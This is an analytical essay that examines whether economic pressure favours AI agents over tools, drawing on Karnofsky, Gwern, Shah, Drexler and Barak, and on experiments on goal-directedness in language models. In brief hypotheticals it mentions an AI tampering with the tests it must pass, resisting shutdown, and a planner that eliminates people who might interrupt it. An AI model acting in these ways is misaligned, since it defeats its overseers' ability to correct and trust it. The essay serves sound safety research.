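# Economic pressure toward AI agency: a claim about products or about cognition

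## What tools, agents, scaffolds and goals are

A Tool AI produces an answer or plan and leaves the action to a person. A navigation app shows a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An Agent AI acts without a person approving each action, as a self-driving car does. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have proposed that developers build only tools. In the best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that developers will not keep to this limit because agents will beat tools in the market.

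If Gwern is right, firms may only wrap their models in software that lets them act, or competition may favour models that themselves have goals and an internal process for pursuing them. These are very different forecasts, and the usual vocabulary blurs them. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a reference page on a forum that hosted much of this debate, contrasts a tool with "an agent with its own action and goal-seeking behavior", which groups action and goal-seeking together. Gwern's definition of an Agent AI includes training by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward).

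### Karnofsky's distinction

The distinction between tools and agents comes from Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used it to criticise the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He described each as a program with two instructions. The first is the same for both: given a data set D, calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well, while the agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change a setting and get another.

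A year earlier, in a correspondence with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had written the tool out as a few lines of code (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The code loops through every possible action, predicts each outcome, scores it by what the user asked for, and then reports the highest-scoring action to the user. Tallinn worried that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that queries the tool repeatedly and acts on the answers, and he asked whether that would turn the tool into an agent. "Probably though not definitely", Karnofsky answered. He had some doubt because a master program that could only send packets of data might accomplish less than an able-bodied, well-funded human.

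A tool and an agent share the calculation that does the maximising, and the label depends entirely on the last instruction. Karnofsky's tool already compares outcomes and picks the action that leads to the best one. He saw no reason for it to trick its user because it has no instruction to get that action performed. A thermostat, by contrast, acts on a room without forecasting anything. So whether a system acts and whether its internals work by aiming at outcomes were separate questions from the start.

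Karnofsky's proposal requires that programmers be able to separate the calculation from the execution, which he thought was possible for nearly all modern software. Language models also meet this condition, but the separation is between the model and whatever acts on its output. Nobody wrote a scoring loop into the model, and nobody can point to the lines where it compares its options. But it outputs text, which does nothing until a person or another program acts on it.

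### How a language model becomes an agent

The ordinary software on the far side of that cut is the scaffold, also called a harness or wrapper. It supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop:

1. A user states a goal in words.
2. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
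3. The model produces text that includes a proposed action, such as a command to run or a search to make.
4. The scaffold picks the action out of the text, executes it and adds the result to the record.
5. The scaffold goes back to step 2, until a stopping rule ends the run.

This is roughly Tallinn's master program, and nothing in it alters the model. The same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) can be used both to chat with people and to operate a company's servers. Much of what an onlooker would call the agent's behaviour comes from the scaffold, which sets the available tools, what counts as success, when to stop, and what to remember.

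Usage of "harness" varies a little. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) applies it to the whole layer of software and configuration around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The difference doesn't affect the economic argument, so "scaffold" can cover both.

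Agentic training, by contrast, changes the weights. The developer trains a model on multi-step tasks in which it acts, and rewards or selects it for the outcome. This also requires a scaffold. Hugging Face explains that during training, the harness runs many loops in parallel and feeds the results back to update the model. If the task is to repair software, the developer might score each attempt by whether the program's tests pass. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The trained model behaves differently wherever people use it, even in a plain chat window.

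Some of the scaffold's work can move into the model this way. A programmer might write a rule that retries a failed command twice and then tries something else. With enough practice, a model may do this unprompted, and the programmer can delete the rule. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists tool choice, stopping, memory updates and error recovery among the functions that training can move into the model. It calls control in external software exogenous and control in the weights endogenous. It nonetheless treats how a model is trained as independent of where the boundary between model and software lies. A scaffold can run a model trained only to predict text or one with a long history of reinforcement learning.

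### What it means to have a goal

A system shows behavioural goal-directedness if it reliably brings about some outcome, whatever the internal process. MacDermott and colleagues give a formal version, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes and criticises. In this version, a decision D is goal-directed towards a utility function U, which ranks outcomes, to the extent that the hypothesis "D is optimising U" predicts the probability distribution of D well. A mouse that turns at random at every junction of a maze gets the minimum score for the goal of reaching the cheese, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best turn gets the maximum.

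A system has goal-directed cognition if some internal process represents an outcome and chooses actions for their expected contribution to that outcome. A model that has seen the same error message many times could reliably fix the error without any such process, by repeating the edit that worked before. A model that does have the process could still keep failing because it plans badly.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model small mazes written as text, asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time, and compared each move with the best one available. Accuracy fell as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. They also trained probes,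 which are small classifiers that predict a given fact from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed with what the probes found. This is decent evidence that the model represents the outcome, but a probe can only show that the information is present, and the model's choices might still depend on something else.

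One of their variations shows how to tell goals apart. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This result fits two hypotheses equally well, that the model fetches keys because they open doors or that it simply heads for keys. To test between them, the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model then picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. So the model mostly treated the key as a means, but it also had some tendency to go for the key that the task does not explain.

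Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes or behavioural tests can settle such questions. Any behaviour fits several goals (for example, winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin), and anyone who reads goals off a model's internals has already assumed something about what a goal looks like there. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and that a score only shows how well some formal model fits the system. This seems right about finely specified goals, but the objection is weaker for coarse questions, which are the ones that matter for the economic argument. One such question is whether a coding agent would tamper with the tests it has to pass, and an experiment like the one with the key can address it.

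Goals also differ in where they come from and how long they last. A task goal comes from a prompt or a scaffold and lapses when the task ends. A standing goal is in the model's learned weights and persists across tasks, prompts and scaffolds. The goal square in the maze is a task goal, since the prompt supplied it. Tallinn came close to this distinction in 2011 when he passed on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of AI systems into oracles that answer questions, genies that fulfil wishes, and sovereigns that have an open-ended mandate. But an agent can have an open-ended mandate without a standing goal. If a prompt tells an agent to keep a shop profitable indefinitely, that may still be a task goal, which the agent would stop pursuing if the prompt were deleted.

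A general disposition is harder to classify. Suppose a model tends to get every task to count as complete. Each prompt supplies the task, but the tendency stays in the weights. If the model really does aim at completion itself, it has a standing goal, even though in daily use it would look like a model that just follows instructions.

### Three claims and the gaps between them

"Agents will outcompete tools" can now mean any of the following.

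- The deployment claim: competition will lead firms to sell systems that act autonomously.
- The training claim: competition will lead developers to train models on the outcomes of their actions.
- The cognition claim: competitive systems must contain goal-directed cognition.

The deployment claim is the easiest to believe. Tallinn suggested a version of it to Karnofsky in 2011, saying that rival groups would be keen to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought it beside the point. The training claim does not follow from the deployment claim, because a firm can serve every customer who wants autonomy by putting a scaffold around a model that never had agentic training, provided the result is good enough. The training claim also requires that such products lose to products built on agentically trained models, by a wide enough margin to repay the cost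 of the training. Karnofsky later moved towards a premise of this sort. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he allowed that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He saw a greater risk than before that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not dismiss the approach.

The training claim does not establish the cognition claim either. Rewarding outcomes selects for whatever produces them. An internal planner would produce them, but so might a very large set of habits, each tied to a kind of situation, with the scaffold keeping the records. The cognition claim therefore needs the added premise that habits are not enough for the work customers pay for, and that only a system that represents outcomes and steers towards them can do that work well enough. Even with that premise,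 the argument establishes only goal-directed cognition about the current task. Showing that the system has standing goals requires a further premise about what training leaves in the weights after the task is over.

The claim about cognition could also be true without the claim about products. A developer could train a model on outcomes because that makes it a better adviser, and then sell it as a tool.

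Which claim is true affects which safeguards would work. Some people told Karnofsky that a race for power would push programmers to build agents anyway. He replied that the appropriate remedy would then be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a sensible answer to the deployment claim, but such measures would do much less about a model whose training had already given it standing goals, because the model would have those goals even when used as a chatbot.

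### One bug, four set-ups

Suppose a booking program crashes whenever a customer enters 29 February, and a test that checks this date fails. A model can try to fix the bug with or without agentic training, and with or without a scaffold.

| | No scaffold | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| No agentic training | A programmer pastes in the code and the error message. The model suggests an edit; the programmer applies it and runs the test. | Software lets the model open files, make edits and run the test, and repeats the loop until the test passes or a step limit ends the run. |
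| Agentic training | The programmer pastes and tests as before, but the developer has rewarded this model for successful repairs. | The rewarded model runs in the loop, and may search, test and backtrack without any rule that tells it to. |

Both systems without a scaffold are Tool AIs and both systems with one are Agent AIs, whatever their training.

If all four were tested on a few hundred bugs, the plain model might repair 20% alone and 45% in a scaffold, while the trained model might repair 25% alone and 70% in a scaffold. These figures are made up. Scaffold and training together add 50 points, but the scaffold's share depends on which is added first. The scaffold adds 25 points if it comes before training and 45 if it comes after, with training adding the rest. Both figures are correct, and the 20-point difference between them comes from combining the scaffold with training. Giving a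 single figure for the scaffold's contribution therefore means choosing an order.

The comparison between the two systems with scaffolds matters most for the economic argument. If the plain model had also reached 68% in its scaffold, a firm could sell a competitive agent without agentic training, and the training claim would not follow from the deployment claim for this kind of work. The 25-point gap supports that inference, as long as customers will pay for the difference.

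A fair comparison is hard to arrange. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that seemingly superficial changes to prompts and tool formats can change a model's behaviour significantly, and that a badly fitted scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. A model trained inside one scaffold will probably do best in that scaffold, which would exaggerate the effect of training. The experiment also needs two copies of a model that differ only in agentic training, and usually only the developer could make them.

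Even a flawless benchmark would measure performance, not goals. The trained model that repairs 70% of the bugs might be forecasting which edit will make the test pass. It might be following habits from training, such as reading the error, opening the file it names, guarding against odd inputs and running the test again. Or it might have a standing goal of making tests pass, which happens to coincide with what the programmer wants. The score would be the same in each case. A low score would not identify the model's goal either, since consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, as Arghal and colleagues point out. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the situation so that they predict different behavior, as with the key and the missing door. One could give the model a bug it cannot fix and a test file it can edit, or move it to a job that has no tests and see whether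 it looks for some.

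## The original argument and what each half of it predicts

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two independent arguments. The economic argument is that customers will pay more for a finished job than for advice on how to do it. The argument about intelligence is that a system able to act will also be better at a tool's own work, such as classifying images or predicting which molecules will make useful drugs. Gwern calls this the more important reason and devotes most of the essay to it.

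### The economic half

Gwern does not number his premises, but the economic argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want outcomes, and advice is only a means to them.
2. If a person has to approve each step, that person's time limits how much the whole process can gain from better AI.
3. As AI improves, the person catches fewer errors and introduces relatively more, so approval is worth less.
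4. In markets and in war, those who remove the person have an advantage, and somebody will always be willing to do it.
5. So people will prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

The claim that people want outcomes is plausible for most of the cases Gwern gives. Someone who asks for directions would usually rather arrive without driving, and an investor would rather have the profit than a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds. The claim is less obvious when people find out what they want by looking at the options, as they do when choosing a house.

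The premise about the person's time rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when part of it gets faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that improves, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose a job takes an hour, half of it computation and half of it human review, so that p is 0.5. If the computation becomes ten times faster, the job takes 33 minutes and S is about 1.8. If the computation becomes instantaneous, the job still takes 30 minutes. No improvement to the AI can more than double output while the review stays as it is. (Gwern also writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The formula gives 1/0.9, or about 11%, which makes no difference to his argument.)

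With the same numbers, the temptation to drop the review grows as the computation gets faster. At the start, dropping it cuts the job from 60 minutes to 30, which doubles output. Once the computation is ten times faster, dropping it cuts the job from 33 minutes to 3, which raises output elevenfold, even though the reviewer is no slower or less careful than before.

The formula assumes that every job waits for its own review. A firm can raise total output by hiring more reviewers, but each job still takes as long as before, which doesn't help a high-speed trading firm that loses the trade if it waits. A firm could also review only one job in ten, which in the example cuts the average time per job from 33 minutes to 6. But the other nine then go ahead without anyone's approval, so the firm is already using an Agent AI for them.

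Gwern's best evidence that approval loses its value comes from advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and the human picked among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of their human member, sometimes through a misclick. Chess has an unambiguous winner and programs far stronger than any person, so it is a good guide to where this process ends, but we can't infer much from it about how soon other work will get there.

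Gwern does not claim that removing people is safe. He cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software went wrong faster than anyone could diagnose the fault. He also allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. The argument therefore predicts constant pressure toward agents, but not when they will be adopted. This makes it hard to refute, since a defender can always attribute a tool's survival to regulation. Tools that survive where mistakes do little harm and no regulation applies, however, do count against it.

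None of these premises depends on how the system works inside. High-speed trading is Gwern's clearest case of a business that cannot keep a human in the loop, and its programs may be very simple. In the discussion below *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post with a confusingly similar title, one commenter compares such a program, which repeats simple instructions very fast, to a shotgun rigged to fire when somebody opens a door. A firm could replace a human trader with it for the reasons Gwern gives, even if its code contained no represented goal. So the economic half supports the deployment claim but is not evidence for or against the other two.

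### Two examples that fit badly

Gwern uses YouTube as an economic example, but the example is about training. The site used to choose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. It then switched to REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, so a video can be credited for what the user watches later. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, 2018) reports live experiments with the method on the site. In a later talk that Gwern quotes, Chen said the change was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and that it could "lead the users toward a different state".

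The product still put videos on a screen, and the user still decided what to watch. The change was in the training, so the example supports the training claim, using a product that is close to a tool.

A recommender may not even need to make the recommendations it learns from. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system that has no access to its environment and learns only from logs that another system produced. The algorithm corrects for the difference between the two systems by reweighting the records. If the new system would recommend a video with probability 0.2 and the old one did so with probability 0.1, the record of that recommendation counts double. This is a borderline case of "agentic training", because the system learns from the outcomes of another system's choices.

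Gwern's other awkward example is Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool. In a note, Gwern calls it a "secret agent". Google presumably tests variations of the app on its users and keeps whatever increases their use. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic the app measures, and they may slow everyone down when each takes the route that looks fastest for them alone. Gwern concludes that Maps has in effect evolved into an agent with a hidden reward.

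This stretches the word too far to be useful here. The company's whole process, including its engineers, may reliably push usage up, which would be behavioural goal-directedness. But that doesn't mean the route-finder represents usage at all, and a driver can still ignore the route.

### The intelligence half

The argument about intelligence needs different premises:

1. Any system that learns or makes inferences faces choices about what to attend to, how long to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run.
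2. A system that makes these choices case by case does better than one that follows a fixed rule.
3. Algorithms that learn how to act in the world can learn to make these choices as well.
4. An agent can always decline to act, so the ability to act never makes it worse.
5. So the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so.

Gwern counts every such choice as an action, and sorts actions by how far they lie from the core of the computation.

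A network can make choices while it works out a single answer. With attention, a translation network gives more weight to some words of the sentence than to others, and can return to a word when it becomes relevant. With adaptive computation, a network also chooses how many times to go over a problem before it answers. Engineers have to add a small penalty for each extra pass, because a network trained only for accuracy will use as many passes as it is allowed.

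Other actions happen during training. Someone has to decide how much to adjust the weights after each batch of examples, and a learning algorithm can take over that decision.

A system may also choose its own data, which is called active learning. Gwern's example is an image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat. Another hundred random photos from the same source would mostly be of dogs, so it does better to select photos of cats.

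The gain can be very large. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which a material breaks. Testing at random points takes on the order of 1/ε tests to locate the cut-off to within ε. Always testing the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time, so it takes about log₂(1/ε) tests. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is roughly 10 tests instead of 1,000. Gwern cites Settles's survey of active learning for this kind of improvement, but the result applies to toy problems, and real data are rarely this simple.

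The next level out is the design of the network itself. A program can try many designs, for instance with different numbers of layers, and keep the one that performs best. A system acts on something outside itself only at the last level, as when a robot arm learns to grip. A long sequence of random movements almost never ends in a successful grip, so a large collection of them would contain almost nothing to learn from, but a robot can make progress by repeating and varying its best attempt so far.

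### How far the internal actions reach

Gwern's evidence that these choices improve performance is good, but he counts attention as an "action", and attention needs no goal about the outside world. It is a set of learned weightings over the input, which training adjusts to make the output more accurate. Today's chatbots use the transformer, a design built around attention, so a plain chatbot performs a vast number of actions in Gwern's sense every time it writes a word. A person can still be the only one who acts on the words. This part of his prediction has fully come true without turning any tool into an agent.

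Adaptive computation trades accuracy against computing time, on terms that engineers set. Active learning goes a little further because the system queries somebody, but only for labels, and the measure of success is its own accuracy.

With automated design, the system that makes the design choices need not be part of the product. An image classifier remains an image classifier even if a reinforcement-learning agent picked its layers. The example suggests that developers who want the best tools may need agents to build them. Gwern lists this among the problems with the tool proposal. It is a real problem for anyone worried about what happens inside laboratories, but it does not show that the tools lose in the market.

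Gwern would reply that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that an algorithm can do more as it models and controls more of them. This seems right as engineering. But it does not show that the economic pressure is equally strong at every layer, or that a system that has learned to choose its inputs well will go on to choose outcomes in the world. Each further step needs separate evidence that it is worthwhile.

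### Learning from one's own trials

The evidence is strongest for systems that learn from the results of their own attempts, and the main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen. They then copied the network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the algorithm made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

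The two networks had the same structure, so comparing them comes close to testing the training claim, although the copy had also had more training in total. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, allowed a cleaner test. It used no human games and began by placing stones at random (Quanta Magazine, 2017). In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero ever did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better within 24 hours.

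Gwern attributes results like these to gaps in human data. Good players avoid terrible moves, so their games contain few of the positions that follow from them, and a program that has only imitated good players has not learned to handle those positions. One mistake puts it in an unfamiliar position, where it makes more mistakes. In bad cases, the accumulated loss grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long produces a hundred times the loss. A system that learns from its own attempts encounters the positions its mistakes lead to during training.

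Self-play fills some gaps slowly. Gwern's example of a gap is the ladder, a long chase across the Go board that good players rarely play out when it is bound to fail. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

This is the best reason in the essay to believe the training claim, and it should apply well beyond games. Software engineers spend a lot of time dealing with the consequences of their own failed repairs, and finished code records few of those. The argument is weaker where trials take a lot of time or money, or where nobody can score the result. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself in a few days, with the rules determining who won, but there is no comparable way to practice negotiating a merger.

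Learning from trials can also improve a system that only answers questions. Willison (2025) quotes a later remark by Gwern that much of the point of a model like o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, was to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 stumbled on a right answer, the developer could cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the rest. The developer could still sell that next model as a tool.

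### Which part of AlphaGo aims at winning

AlphaGo does have goal-directed cognition, but programmers wrote most of it by hand. Before each move the program explores possible continuations. At every point in a continuation it follows the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where s is the position. Q is the average result of the continuations that the program has explored through that move. The bonus u is larger for moves to which a network gives a high probability P, and it shrinks as the number of visits N grows, so that the program also looks at neglected moves. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. This is an explicit procedure for choosing actions by their expected contribution to a win.

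Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network was a better source of P than the self-play network, even though the self-play network regularly beat it. They guess that this is because humans consider a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play training settles on the single best one. But AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, gave better estimates when it was trained on the self-play network's games.

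The forum post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?* starts from the view that AlphaGo demonstrates reasoning from consequences, and expresses some surprise that the program played better with a component that merely recognises which moves are normal. Commenters pointed out that this component saves the search from wasting time, and that the moves most worth examining are not always those most likely to win. AlphaGo played best when it combined this component, which works like a set of habits, with a planner written in ordinary code.

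AlphaGo Zero's results give an idea of how much training and scaffolding each contribute. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After training, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 without any look-ahead search, close to the 3,144 that the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion reached with search. Adding search, which acts as the scaffold here, raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points, to 5,185.

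The network and the search also improved each other. During training, AlphaGo Zero's developers adjusted the network to match the moves that the search preferred, and the improved network then made the search stronger. The weights came to store some of what the search had found by looking ahead, so the network could estimate which moves were good before any search began. Training can absorb the results of planning in this way, but this leaves open whether the network also learned to plan.

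### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a very short proof that an agent never has to be worse than a tool. An agent that does nothing except communicate is a tool. So if T is the set of behaviours open to a tool and A the set open to an agent, A contains all of T, and for any score V

$$\max_{a \in A} V(a) \;\ge\; \max_{t \in T} V(t)$$

The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in any smaller set it contains. This is valid but proves very little, because the two best options could be equally good. Gwern concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two kinds of system equally intelligent.

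The proof also concerns the best possible behaviour, whereas a firm gets only the behaviour its training finds. Gwern addresses this with two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and where action does help, it needs a long enough horizon for the gains to outweigh the losses from exploring. Elsewhere in the essay he admits that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train and may need more data, but he claims that they perform better than non-agents when data and computing power are plentiful.

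This can matter a great deal to a buyer. In an invented example, after a million training examples a tool deals correctly with 90% of a factory's faults, while an agent still learning when to leave the machines alone deals correctly with 85%. After a hundred million, the tool reaches 93% and the agent 96%. The proof is about the comparison at a hundred million, but a factory with a million examples would do better to buy the tool.

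The condition about data is hardest to meet where mistakes are rare but ruinous. An agent cannot learn from ordinary experience to avoid an action that bankrupts its owner once in ten years. An owner who cannot check whether the agent has learned to avoid it may sensibly remove the option, even though a perfect agent would never have used it. This is also the main reason people restrict each other's powers, and a proof about perfect agents does not account for it.

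Nor does the proof bear on cognition, since its sets contain only behaviours.

### The missing premise

The desire for outcomes and the burden of approval support the deployment claim, and the proof adds a little support where its conditions hold. Learning from trials supports the training claim, at least for work that a developer can simulate and score. Attention, adaptive computation and automated design don't support any of the three claims on their own, and nothing so far supports the cognition claim.

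Gwern comes closest to making a claim about cognition in a remark about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a tool that searches for a plan and finds one that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt. He expects software to find such plans once it is capable enough. Gwern suggests that a tool cannot become that capable unless it can find such plans. If he is right, even the best tools must contain goal-directed cognition. But he gives this idea only one sentence, and hardly any of the research he cites is about it.

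The argument still lacks the premise that trained habits are not enough, and AlphaGo shows that this premise must also rule out a planner in the surrounding software. AlphaGo needed a planner, but ordinary code was enough to provide one. That planner also served only a task goal, winning the current game.

The premise could also be true for reasons unrelated to agentic training. In a note to the essay, Gwern says he found the danger of planning inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. If learning to predict text is enough to produce planning, a model could acquire goal-directed cognition before anyone rewards it for an outcome, and competition between tools and agents would have little to do with it.

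*Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a tool could find for almost any goal is to turn itself into an agent with that goal, because the AI is its owner's most effective resource. This assumes a tool that already searches through plans and includes itself among the means. The argument may hold for such a tool, but it gives no reason to expect tools to be like that. *AGI isn't just a technology*, another forum post, cites Gwern's essay to support the view that humanity will not stop short of "fully agentic" AI, meaning systems with long-range goals that make new plans to achieve them. The reason it gives is that agents are desirable because they can actually do things, but the shotgun and the door can also do things, and they have no long-range goals.

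*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, at least connects the economic half of the argument to the half about cognition. It repeats that users want agents and that investors are excited about them, but it also predicts that AI systems will get better at taking initiative as developers train them on harder and harder problems. That prediction is about what training does to a model, and the enthusiasm of users and investors is no evidence for it.

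## The case that the pressure reaches only products

A person can accept the economic half of Gwern's argument and still deny that competition will give AI models goals. On this view, firms will sell systems that act without approval because customers want finished jobs. But the goal of a job can stay with the customer or in the software around the model, and the model can be useful without any goal of its own.

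### What efficiency asks for

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that even a superintelligent agent need not pursue a goal. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through them and rating their consequences. One of Shah's examples is imitation. A system that has learned to behave like a particular person does act, so it is an Agent AI, but Shah does not count it as goal-directed. (Critics reply that copying someone who pursues goals may take the same kind of computation.)

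Shah still thinks it quite likely that economic efficiency will make advanced systems goal-directed by default, but he thinks the usual argument for this proves less than people suppose. People have goals and build AI to reach them, so the person and the AI together should steer towards those goals, but it doesn't follow that the AI must do so by itself. If the AI is much more intelligent than the person, the person will do best to delegate most decisions, and the AI may then look mostly goal-directed. Even a small human role could matter, though. Shah imagines a person who decides each day what the AI should do, and an AI that plans only for that day. He thinks such a system could be extremely powerful without long-term goals.

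Under Amdahl's law, the arrangement seems to slow the work only slightly. Suppose a manager spends 10 minutes each morning on instructions and the AI then works for 8 hours. Dropping the manager would speed up the whole process by only about 2%. But if the AI becomes a hundred times faster and the assignments stay the same size, it finishes in about 5 minutes, and dropping the manager would triple the output. The manager can avoid becoming a bottleneck by assigning a hundred times as much work at once, but then the AI has to plan much further between instructions. The manager's share of the time therefore stays small only if the assignments grow with the AI's speed. Shah does not claim that this would be safe, and he suspects that even a single day of very powerful planning would not be.

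An AI that plans for a day also has goal-directed cognition, though its goal is limited to the task and ends by the evening. Shah's example is therefore a reason to think that the market can do without standing goals, but not that it can do without planning inside the model.

### Jobs that end

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. Customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Developers can build systems for each kind of job, including the job of developing new services. Some of these products will be agents, but Drexler claims that nobody has a compelling practical reason to build a single general agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

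Drexler considers two reasons people give for thinking such an agent unavoidable. The first is that AI that improves itself will become such an agent. He answers that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as design, testing and upgrading, which different systems can do, so AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. The second reason is that a general agent would be uniquely useful. He answers that a collection of services that can produce any new service on request can already do whatever the general agent could.

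The argument depends on tasks being limited. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version would not need one. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would help a system with long-range aims, but would be wasted effort for a translation system. Drexler expects developers who optimise a system for a limited task to remove such waste, leaving the system "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

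Short jobs can add up to a long project. Shah describes one service that produces a plan within an hour and another that spends an hour carrying out the next step, then leaves instructions for whatever runs next. Each service's own work has a horizon of an hour, but the plan could cover ten years. Together, the services would then show behavioural goal-directedness over a decade, though the long-range aim would exist only in the notes they passed along.

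Reinforcement learning often has limits too. In theory, it favours behaviour that maximises reward for the rest of time, but in practice developers divide training into episodes and score each one. A model that spent an episode earning money to use in a later one would get a worse score for the first, so training would tend to select against it. Shah argues that to train an AI chief executive in the standard way, a developer would have to let it run companies for whole careers, many times over. He expects developers to need some other method, which might not produce a long-term goal. Training on shorter stretches of the job might also work if what the model learned carried over to the full job, but in 2019 Shah doubted that it would carry over well enough.

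Making money has no natural limit, and plenty of people would buy a system that did it, so Drexler goes too far when he suggests that essentially all practical tasks have natural limits. In his own example, a system with internet access, trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid. An owner can impose a limit, for instance by letting a trading system risk a million pounds until Friday and then reviewing the results. Drexler's conclusion holds for this kind of work if a mandate renewed every week earns nearly as much as an open-ended one. If it earns much less, some owners will choose the open-ended mandate, though even that could be a task goal.

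Drexler also thinks that people will probably build general agents anyway, unless someone prevents it, because so many want them to exist. That would be a cause for concern, but not a result of economic pressure.

### Where the ability comes from

Drexler argues from which products firms have reason to build. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also separates intelligence from agency, but he argues from where developers use their computing power. He accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that they can work without a human in the loop. But he thinks the most effective way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data. He calls the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift" and estimates that it accounts for 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5. A stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would still be mostly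 such a predictor, with some further training and a well-chosen prompt added.

His main reason is that learning from action is slow. A developer who wants trillions of learning steps cannot have the model act and wait for a reward each time. Suppose a model needs 3.6 trillion rewards, the number of steps in Barak's example, and each takes a second to arrive. One copy of the model would need more than 100,000 years. A million copies working in parallel would need about six weeks, which is practical. But if each reward took an hour of work, they would need about 400 years. The argument is strong for long tasks and much weaker for quick ones that a computer can score.

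*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* helps explain why a predictor can be so good at work it has never done. People produce text and code while trying to get things done, so both contain solutions, procedures and corrected mistakes that an agent would need a lot of trial and error to rediscover. A model that learns from them starts with good ways to break up a task, even if its training never involved carrying one out. It will still lack practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which Gwern stresses is missing from human data.

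The share of computation is a poor guide to what steers a system, though. A model could get nearly all its knowledge from prediction, while brief further training changed what it used that knowledge for. Barak's figure also describes an early generation of chatbots. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, which is more recent, reports that developers increasingly train agents on the results of their actions. If a developer used a hundred times as much computation for everything after prediction, that part would rise from 0.1% of the total to about 9%, which can be enough for a lot of practice when the total is very large.

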